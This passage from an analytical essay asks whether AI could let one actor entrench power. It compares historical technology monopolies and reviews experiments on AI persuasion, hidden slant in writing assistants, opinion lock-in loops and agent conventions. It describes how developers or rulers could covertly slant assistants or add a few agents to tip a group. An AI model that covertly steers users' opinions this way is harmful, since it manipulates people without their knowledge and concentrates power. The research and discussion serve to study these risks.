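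The objection applies more strongly to the total probabilities than to comparisons between routes. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about everything may still be right that a head of government faces fewer obstacles than a company, because other people can examine the reason: governments have soldiers, and companies need permission to operate. The ranking would change if governments were slow to notice a company's growing power or unwilling to use force against it. Governments have confronted dominant technology companies before, which provides some evidence on this point.

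## What past technology monopolies show

American governments have confronted several companies that dominated how people communicated or found information, and from 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. None of these monopolies led to permanent control over anyone. Different forces ended or limited them, and some of those forces might be missing if an actor became dominant through AI.

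### Why a small lead can grow

The *Pólya urn*, a standard example in probability theory, shows how early luck can decide a contest between two technologies. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance that the first four draws are all red is one in five (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5). If that happens, the urn holds five red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 5/6. If the balls are customers and the colours are rival products, each new customer chooses a product with probability equal to its market share.

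This urn rarely produces anything close to a monopoly. From five red balls and one blue, the red share rises to 6/7 with probability 5/6 and falls to 5/7 with probability 1/6, so on average it stays at 5/6. Each draw also changes the share less as the urn fills, by under a tenth of a percentage point once it holds a thousand balls. The share therefore settles at a level that depends mostly on the early draws. Before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so one colour ends up with more than 95% in only one case in ten.

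A monopoly needs stronger feedback, in which a product's chance of winning the next customer rises more than in proportion to its share. Suppose the chance of drawing a color is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With five red balls and one blue, the next draw is red with probability 25/26, or about 96%, and there is an 80% chance that blue never comes up again. Under the original rule, blue is certain to come up again eventually.

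*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) studies markets in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives railways as an example, because a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

Customers in Arthur's model also have different tastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of them value product A 10 points above product B, the other half value B 10 points above A, and each existing user of a product adds a tenth of a point to its value. Customers buy the product they prefer while the two have similar numbers of users. Once either product is more than 100 users ahead, its larger network outweighs a preference for the other, and everybody buys it from then on. Customers of the two kinds arrive in random order, so one product will eventually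 get that far ahead, on average after about 10,000 sales.

Arthur concludes that the winner isn't necessarily the better technology, that nobody could predict it from supply and demand alone, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. In the example, a tiny subsidy would save B when it was 101 users behind. If the government waited until B was 1,000 behind, it would have to offer 90 points even to customers who preferred B. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, calls this resistance to taxes and subsidies inflexibility. But the model describes only one market and leaves out courts, foreign governments and later inventions that might make both products obsolete.

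### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of this kind of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which typewriter makers adopted in the 1870s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argues that touch typing locked the layout in, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most employers had. When August Dvorak patented a rearranged keyboard in 1936, an employer who switched to it would have had to retrain his typists, who might then leave.

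In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reply that they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Dvorak's supporters rely heavily on a 1944 US Navy study in which retrained typists became as much as 75% faster, according to *The Dvorak keyboard layout* from Interesting Thing of the Day. But Liebowitz and Margolis found that the Navy measured its two groups differently. For the Dvorak typists, it compared the first day of training with the last. For typists given extra QWERTY training, it compared the average of the first four days with the average of the last four, which hid some of their improvement. A 1956 government study found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak.

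Neil Kay's research gives each side some support. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), he used probability to test stories about the keyboard's origins, and the results strongly favour David's arguments. But he found in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

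The dispute is partly about the meaning of lock-in. An essay on FindLaw reserves the term for an inferior outcome that persists although people know of a better one and could switch to it at modest cost. By that standard, a tyranny that was very hard to overthrow would not count. *AGI and Lock-in* requires only that the outcome has become much less uncertain, so QWERTY's survival for about 150 years is evidence of persistence whichever layout is faster. But nobody owns QWERTY, and its success gives no one the kind of power over typists that a company can have over the users of a network it controls.

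### Western Union and the Associated Press

By 1866 more than 500 American telegraph companies had emerged, fought and merged, according to *Revolutions in Communication* (2023). Western Union combined with its main rivals that year and gained what Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* calls a nearly total monopoly. The Associated Press (AP), a group of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news by wire, depended on Western Union's lines. Blondheim's *News over the Wires* describes AP as the first private national monopoly in the United States and Western Union as the first industrial one. The two were allies from 1867 to 1881, when AP got favourable terms and its newspapers gave Western Union their business. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in a passage reposted on the blog Dialogic (2013), calls AP the only source of "instant" national or European news at the time.

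They used this position in the presidential election of 1876, when early results favoured the Democrat Samuel Tilden over the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes. Western Union, which kept a copy of every telegram, supported Hayes. History News Network describes how the company leaked a telegram to the *New York Times* to try to stop Hayes from conceding. Several states then argued for months over who had won. Lasar (2011) writes that Western Union secretly gave leading Democrats' telegrams to AP's general agent, who passed on what he learned to the Hayes camp with instructions. Meanwhile, the company insisted that it kept all messages strictly private. AP's reports favoured the Republicans so consistently that Tilden's supporters called it the "Hayessociated Press".

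Hayes won by a single electoral vote, after a commission of congressmen and judges awarded him every disputed state by 8 votes to 7. The contest was so close that the leaks may have decided it, but so may many other things. The two companies couldn't choose the winner of every election, since the Democrats won the House in both 1874 and 1876. Their alliance also had weaknesses. According to notes on *News Over the Wires*, AP constantly had to negotiate with Western Union, and AP's New York and western branches split.

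Congress tried to restrain Western Union almost from the start. The Telegraph Act of 1866 let other companies build lines along post roads and gave the government an option to buy the lines of companies that accepted its terms. A later campaign to put the telegraph under the Post Office, as Britain had done, failed. *Revolutions in Communication* notes that some of the same campaigners then helped create the telephone system, which did far more damage to Western Union. ETHW's *Western Union* recounts that Alexander Graham Bell offered the company his telephone patent, but it refused and built a competing system. It gave up the telephone business in 1879 because Bell had the stronger patents. A much smaller company could defeat Western Union in a new market, but only because courts would enforce its patents.

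### The Bell System

Bell's company became the next communications monopoly. Its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies had about half of the country's telephones. AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, bought many of these competitors and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1909 it also took control of Western Union. The government threatened an antitrust suit, and in December 1913 AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised that the company would sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies without approval, and let independent companies use its long-distance lines. This agreement is now called the Kingsbury Commitment.

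That last promise is an early example of *interconnection*, which requires a dominant network to exchange traffic with others. It saved many independents from isolation but removed their main reason to build a rival national network, so it may have strengthened AT&T. Congress loosened the limits on purchases in 1921. By mid-century, Bell had about 80% of American telephones and carried nearly all long-distance calls, and regulators set many of its prices.

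In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most unregulated businesses, including computer sales. It also had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly free of charge. The decree left the telephone monopoly intact but kept the company from extending it to a new industry.

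AT&T also forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its network. The rule covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private, until a court ruled for its maker in 1956. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network, and struck down the general ban on attachments. This made it possible for other companies to sell answering machines and modems, which later connected millions of homes to the internet.

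MCI built microwave links between cities and competed with AT&T in long-distance calls. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 and settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. Its share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to roughly half over about a decade. The separation was not permanent, because one of the regional firms bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, but by then mobile and cable companies offered alternatives.

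Bell could have eavesdropped on far more private communications than Western Union could. But it had much less influence over public opinion, because the law required it to carry its customers' calls on equal terms and it had no partner that supplied the nation's news. A network's power over minds seems to depend on the rules it operates under as well as its market share.

### Microsoft

In the 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. Programmers wrote for Windows because most customers had it, and customers bought Windows because most programs ran on it. Arthur described this kind of feedback. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then the technology chief of Microsoft's competitor Sun Microsystems, saying that Sun launched the Java programming language on the basis of Arthur's ideas. Java programs could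 run on different operating systems, which threatened to make the choice of operating system less important. Netscape's web browser posed a similar threat.

Microsoft built its own browser into Windows, restricted what computer makers could do to promote Netscape, and encouraged programmers to write Java code that worked only on Windows. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 1998. Two years later, the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-system company and an applications company. In 2001, an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up. The settlement barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and made it disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their products work with Windows. Court supervision ended in 2011.

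Windows still leads on desktop computers, so the original monopoly never really ended. It became less important because people began doing many of the same things through websites and then on phones, most of which run Google's Android or Apple's iOS. It is hard to tell how much the antitrust case contributed. The settlement may have made Microsoft more reluctant to obstruct young web companies, but those companies might have succeeded anyway.

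### Google search

Google entered a crowded search market in the late 1990s and won it with a better search engine, as Vaheesan (2026) acknowledges in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. It later protected its lead by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make Google the default. By 2020 it handled about 90% of American searches, and in 2021 it paid more than $26 billion for default placement. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had maintained its monopoly illegally. According to his opinion on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), the contracts denied rivals the queries they needed to improve. More searches produce better results, which attract more searches, so the payments helped Google improve its search engine while holding back its rivals.

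The judge's September 2025 opinion barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants. It also ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and data on what users click, and to supply them with search results for up to 40% of their queries in the first year. The judgment runs for six years. Google may still pay for default placement if each agreement lasts no more than a year and leaves the partner free to offer rival products.

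The Justice Department had also asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which accounts for about 20% of American searches. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains why the judge refused. He reasoned that courts should order a sale only with great caution, that the illegal contracts had not closed off Chrome, and that ample evidence showed good products and other lawful conduct had helped Google keep its monopoly. Separating Chrome from the Google systems it relies on would also be "incredibly messy and highly risky". He rejected a complete ban on payments because it could harm the browser developers and phone companies that rely partly on Google's money. The more others depend on a dominant company, the more a strong remedy may hurt them, so a company could protect itself by making others depend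 on it.

Enforcement has been slow. The package was finalised in December 2025 (Konnath, *Google Search Judge Issues Finalized Antitrust Mandates*, 2025), but in late October 2026 the judge was concerned that preparations for sharing data and results were still going slowly (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Both sides have appealed. Google says it earned its dominance, while the states want a ban on default payments. The states argue in a brief that without a ban, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of past misconduct (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

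In September 2026, a second judge refused to break up Google, in a case about the technology for selling advertisements on other companies' websites. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that she ordered Google to connect its tools with an open industry standard and let publishers export their data. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, thinks the courts have found serious offences but left Google able to repeat them. European regulators have gone further in some respects. They require Google to share search data with both ordinary search engines and AI services that include a search function, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google has appealed there too.

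AI chatbots may do more to weaken Google's monopoly than any of these orders. When the district court issued its 2025 opinion, no rival had taken market share from Google. But Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and an Apple executive testified that chatbots were a likely cause. Google's own AI summaries, however, had increased its American searches by 1.5–2%. AI could therefore replace Google's monopoly or help extend it.

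Google has more influence over what people read than Bell or Microsoft had, because it decides which pages appear first. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the suing states also accused Google of illegally favouring its own products, but the judge rejected that claim. More competitors would give people other places to look, but the American remedies would not help them detect a slant in the search engine they already use.

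### The American nuclear monopoly

Courts could summon these companies because a state had authority over them. No higher authority governed the United States when it tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb a little over four years later, on 29 August 1949.

The United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented what became known as the Baruch Plan. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from the mines onwards. The authority would have the right to inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working.

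The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, settle the details of inspection later, and keep its veto. Each side's proposed order would have left the other exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have made the Americans disarm before they could check whether anyone was cheating. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

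The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a time that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. American leaders did not try to turn their nuclear lead into permanent supremacy, for several reasons.

The United States had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Few aircraft could carry them, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Even after a surrender, the Americans would have had to occupy an enormous country. Their armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, because voters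 and soldiers wanted the troops home.

American leaders also had moral and political objections to starting a war of conquest, and many thought they had more time. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, helped the Soviet Union build one sooner. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, so a monopoly lasting until then would have been far more dangerous to America's rivals.

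The American nuclear monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could destroy cities with the bomb, but it couldn't use the bomb to police them or persuade anyone to obey. An actor with loyal AI soldiers and officials would not have that limitation, and might also use AI to find spies and delay rival projects. American reluctance to exploit the monopoly was a kind of protection that could apply to any technology, but it depended on who held the lead, and a ruler like Stalin might not have been so reluctant.

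### How well the comparison holds

| Case | Duration of dominance | Source of advantage | Reach over what people could read or say | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union and AP | About three decades from 1866; the alliance lasted from 1867 to 1881 | Mergers, a national network and exclusive access to news | Large: it read private telegrams and slanted the news | The telephone and enforceable patents |
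| Bell System | 1913–1984 | Long-distance lines, acquisitions and regulatory protection | Small: it had to carry calls on equal terms | Regulators, rivals and the courts |
| Microsoft | About two decades from 1990 in personal computing; still the leader on desktops | Programs that ran only on Windows, and restrictive contracts | Small | The web and phones, perhaps with help from the courts |
| Google search | Since the 2000s | Better results, data from users and default contracts | Large: it ranks what people find | Nothing yet; court orders and chatbots may limit it |
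| American atomic bomb | 1945–1949 | Scientific and industrial lead | Almost none, apart from secrecy about nuclear research | A foreign power |

These cases give some reason for optimism. New technology repeatedly made an established network less important, and the dominant company often failed to recognise or gain control of it. Western Union turned down the telephone, and Microsoft never became a major phone company. Interconnection also helped outsiders build things that the network's owner had not planned, such as modems after the Carterfone decision. Break-ups are rarer. The government broke up Bell, but American judges have since rejected break-ups of Microsoft and Google.

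The outsiders who challenged past technology monopolies usually needed protection. Bell had patents that Western Union could not ignore, and regulators let MCI compete. An actor strong enough to resist the state could have seized the new technology or arrested its inventors. It might also own the next invention from the start. If AI does most research, and one company has by far the best AI, a new technology may be much less likely to come from outside that company.

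Courts may also be too slow. The government sued Google in October 2020, and six years later competitors were still waiting for some of the remedies. If AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, a six-year case would span sixty years of progress at the old pace. By the time a court ordered a company to share its data, the government that brought the case might depend on that company for its defence.

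The US nuclear monopoly is more relevant to an actor with no state above it, and it was the shortest of these monopolies. But the rival that ended it, the Soviet Union, was of comparable size and already had an army and a large scientific establishment. A dominant AI actor might face no such rival, or might prevent one from catching up.

The cases are also a biased sample. Companies that tried to dominate a technology and failed are mostly forgotten, so famous monopolies make dominance look more common than it is. They can also make dominance look more fragile than it is, because historians and lawyers pay special attention to monopolies that ended in a dramatic lawsuit or an invention. All five cases are American, and four involve private companies that could lose in court.

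State-backed control of information has sometimes lasted longer. In 1557, a royal charter gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild, control over most printing in England. The Crown wanted help suppressing dissent, and the guild's members wanted protection from competitors. With interruptions, the arrangement lasted almost 140 years, until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. Someone who started with cases like this one might conclude that a monopoly over what people read lasts longest when the state benefits from it.

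Even a well-chosen list of five monopolies would prove little. If each had an independent 20% chance of becoming permanent, there would still be a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of them did. The oldest case here also began only about 160 years ago, so even if one of these monopolies had lasted until today, we could not know that it was permanent.

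## Experiments on persuasion, uniformity and group behaviour

Nobody can work out how many voters Western Union and the Associated Press swayed in 1876, because there was no similar group of Americans who read other news. Researchers who study AI can create such a comparison by randomly assigning people to use a system that pushes an opinion or one that doesn't, then asking both groups what they think. Most of these experiments last minutes, and the participants remain free to read and talk elsewhere.

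### Conversations meant to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political statement out of 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. On average the models moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9.

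Information about the user barely made the models more persuasive. Models given a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some cases her age and politics, gained less than half a point. The company that stores the woman's diary might therefore gain less from it than feared, though these experiments didn't give models anything so intimate.

Size mattered more, with ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade best. With its help, a small *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, improved from about 6 points to 9 and matched the older of the two GPT-4o versions. A developer with a secret training method might therefore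 gain an advantage, but a rival with little money could also build an effective persuader.

The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, many of them wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors were probably a by-product, because telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

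Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. On ten British policy questions, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. It beat ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers in a three-week persuasion tournament by 5.6, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not reliably make the debaters more persuasive.

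The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A platform or a legislature could in principle impose the same limits.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus, then had either an AI or one of 18 canvassers ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The main weakness is that the sums were small and the conversations were typed exchanges between strangers. Canvassers might do better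 in person, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk.

Changing an opinion may not change what a person does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. In a further experiment, using information about the issue to argue a case was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to act. A ruler who wanted people's votes could therefore use different methods from one who only wanted their agreement in surveys.

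### How long the effects last

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. They measured those beliefs again after two months, which according to Hackenburg and colleagues was the longest follow-up of AI persuasion until 2026. The AI argued for well-supported conclusions, which participants would probably hear again from other people, so the result may not hold for an AI that argues for something false.

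Political persuasion fades faster. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the team that ran the contest with human experts recontacted its participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policies, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

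Other studies, with shorter follow-ups, disagree about whether the effects last. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had 1,104 Democrats chat with a bot for five minutes, either about Republicans' views on the environment or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people warmer towards them, but most of the effect disappeared within a week. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used AI to help 400 people reflect on the limits of their own knowledge, and the difference from the control group was as large after two weeks as it was at first. Participants rated themselves on a general attitude and nobody argued with them, so the result is only weak evidence about political pressure.

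A persuader could make up for the effect fading by talking to the person again. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of any shift survives a month. If the conversations happen at regular intervals and a share *r* of the shift survives each interval, the total settles at 10/(1 − *r*) points just after each conversation. The table is illustrative, because nobody has tested whether repeated effects add up like this.

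| Interval between conversations | Shift just after a conversation | Shift just before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 10.7 points | 0.7 points |
| One month | 16.7 points | 6.7 points |
| One week | 48.8 points | 38.8 points |

The weekly figure is surely too high, since people who already agree shift less. But an assistant that someone uses every day could still have far more effect than a campaign that reaches them once. On these assumptions, the effect would fade once the conversations stopped, so a controller would need permanent access to make it last.

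### Influence that people don't notice

Someone using a writing assistant may not see that anyone is trying to convince her, as she would in an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment covered only one topic.

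The Cornell experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested whether a slanted AI writing assistant could change people's opinions on standardised tests, the death penalty, votes for convicted criminals, genetically modified crops and fracking. Most people did not notice the slant. The assistant argued against the death penalty but for fracking, so its slant did not always favour one political side. People who wrote without AI were the comparison group. In the second experiment the researchers also asked for opinions beforehand, so they could track changes in each person's views. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the range. Only about a third of participants rejected the suggestions, according to Folhapress' *Em teste,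 sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026).

The researchers slanted these assistants on purpose, but ordinary models may be slanted without anyone intending it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes a test in which models from several developers rewrote social media posts on contested topics. The models changed the posts' positions even when told to preserve their meaning, and tended to push in the same directions, such as towards gun control and against the death penalty. In simulations based on real networks from X and Facebook, these small changes added up and gradually shifted opinion. The simulations didn't measure whether actual users changed their minds.

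Switching supplier would protect the woman with the memory aid against one company's deliberate slant, but not against any slant that models from different companies share.

### Feedback between models and their users

Shared slants could also make people more alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side on the question. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* and found that AI rewriting reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21–50%. The core content survived, so people whose writing looks alike may still think differently.

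The effect could grow if models learn from people who have already learned from models. In a laboratory test, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* had people judge whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed and almost never when it matched. Over 300 trials, they became more biased than they were before using the AI. But few people hold firm views about such faces, so they may have changed their answers more readily than they would on politics.

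Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this loop mathematically. One AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user takes her own noisy measurements, tells the AI what she believes, and receives a summary of everyone's beliefs. She treats the summary as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice and becomes too confident. The AI then learns from her excessive confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

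The result depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each time old confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂, where *N* − 1 is the number of users. If this product is 1 or less, new measurements eventually correct the errors. If it is more than 1, the old confidence grows faster than new evidence can arrive, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are even slightly above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

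That threshold is low mainly because the AI in the example adds up its users' confidence. If it gave each of the 100 users a hundredth of the weight, the product would equal *λ*₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their theorem also counts any wrong answer as false, however small the error, and the example leaves out conversations between users. Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data could make the group's beliefs more accurate again.

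They then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum, on a question such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The agents consulted an "authority", run by the same model, that had seen every agent's opinion. On all four topics, the agents moved close to one end of the range of opinion. In one case, two opposing camps had almost completely merged after 200 rounds. The agents received no new evidence about the topics, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* warns that the biases of language models can make simulated debates less realistic.

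Evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when a newer version replaced an older one, since most other influences change gradually, and it did on all three dates they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

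These data do not show that the feedback loop caused the decline. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and the researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks the topics people write about rather than their opinions, and two people who both ask about abortion may want opposite laws. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing the cause directly with a browser extension that changes chatbots' answers for a random group of users.

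### Conventions among AI agents

Groups of AI agents can also become uniform without a central authority. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five turns and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With all four models tested, every group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

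The groups also favoured some letters for reasons that tests of single agents would miss. When agents based on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third turn they chose it about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to successes and failures with each letter. This small preference then spread as agents copied what had worked. In a mathematical version of the game without such biases, every letter is equally likely to win.

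Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone could be as low as 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) and as high as 67% with Llama 2. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

In a world of many AI agents, an actor might therefore be able to change what most of them do while controlling only a few. This would be easier for a host that can quietly add agents to a network, as in a Sybil attack. Developers could test every agent separately and still miss how the group will behave. However, the same mechanism might let a few determined dissenters overturn a convention that someone has already imposed. *The emergence of consensus* notes that agreement in real societies is often fragile, and gives the example of changing attitudes to unmarried couples. To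 make a convention permanent, a ruler would probably have to control who can join the group.

The game is very different from politics. The agents had no reason to prefer one letter over another except to match their partners, and every group consisted of copies of one model. The Llama 3 agents in the test with committed minorities remembered only three turns, so three meetings in a row with dissenters could erase the old convention from an agent's memory. Agents with long memories or firm instructions might be much harder to convert.

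### Rival persuaders and public distrust

The persuasion experiments gave each participant one persuader at a time, whereas in politics someone usually argues back. If opposing effects simply cancelled out, which these experiments didn't test, two sides with equally good AI would leave opinion unchanged, and a side with AI would keep its 4.6-point lead over a side with elite debaters. The success of the small open-weight model suggests that rivals could afford to compete, at least while such models remain available.

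Equal access to AI wouldn't remove the developer's power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for, and so favour one side even when both use them. Competition therefore protects people better when rivals use models from different developers.

Distrust of AI seems to be a weak defence once a conversation has begun. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, and warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots changed minds even though people perceived them as AI. That suggests distrust has some effect, but not enough to stop the persuasion. People are also poor at spotting false claims. In the contest with human experts,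 the number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

Relying on AI to detect falsehoods may make this worse. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people used an AI and then judged new items without help in the same session. Their accuracy on these new items fell over four weeks. Distrust might work better by keeping people from starting such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine if nobody paid them.

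### From influence to control

Cost is the clearest reason to expect large-scale influence. The canvassers in the experiment earned £140 an hour. At that rate, a million 14-minute conversations would cost about £33 million, excluding any time between them. An AI system could hold those conversations simultaneously if its owner had enough computers. Even a two-point shift that lasted ten months could decide a close election if it also changed votes.

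Control over a whole population would require much more. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. More than half of those who talked to the AI were still unconvinced right after the conversation, when the effect was strongest. A ruler who relied on persuasion would need another way to deal with them.

A ruler who controlled everything people read could repeat a message every day and block any reply, so the experiments may underestimate what he could achieve. Testing this would mean cutting participants off from other sources for years, which no ethics committee would allow.

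## How concentrated AI systems are today

A few companies already supply most of the AI assistants people use, though nobody controls everything people read. A chatbot needs chips, a data centre to run them in, a trained model, and an app or website where people can use it. A company that dominates one of these layers may have strong competitors in another.

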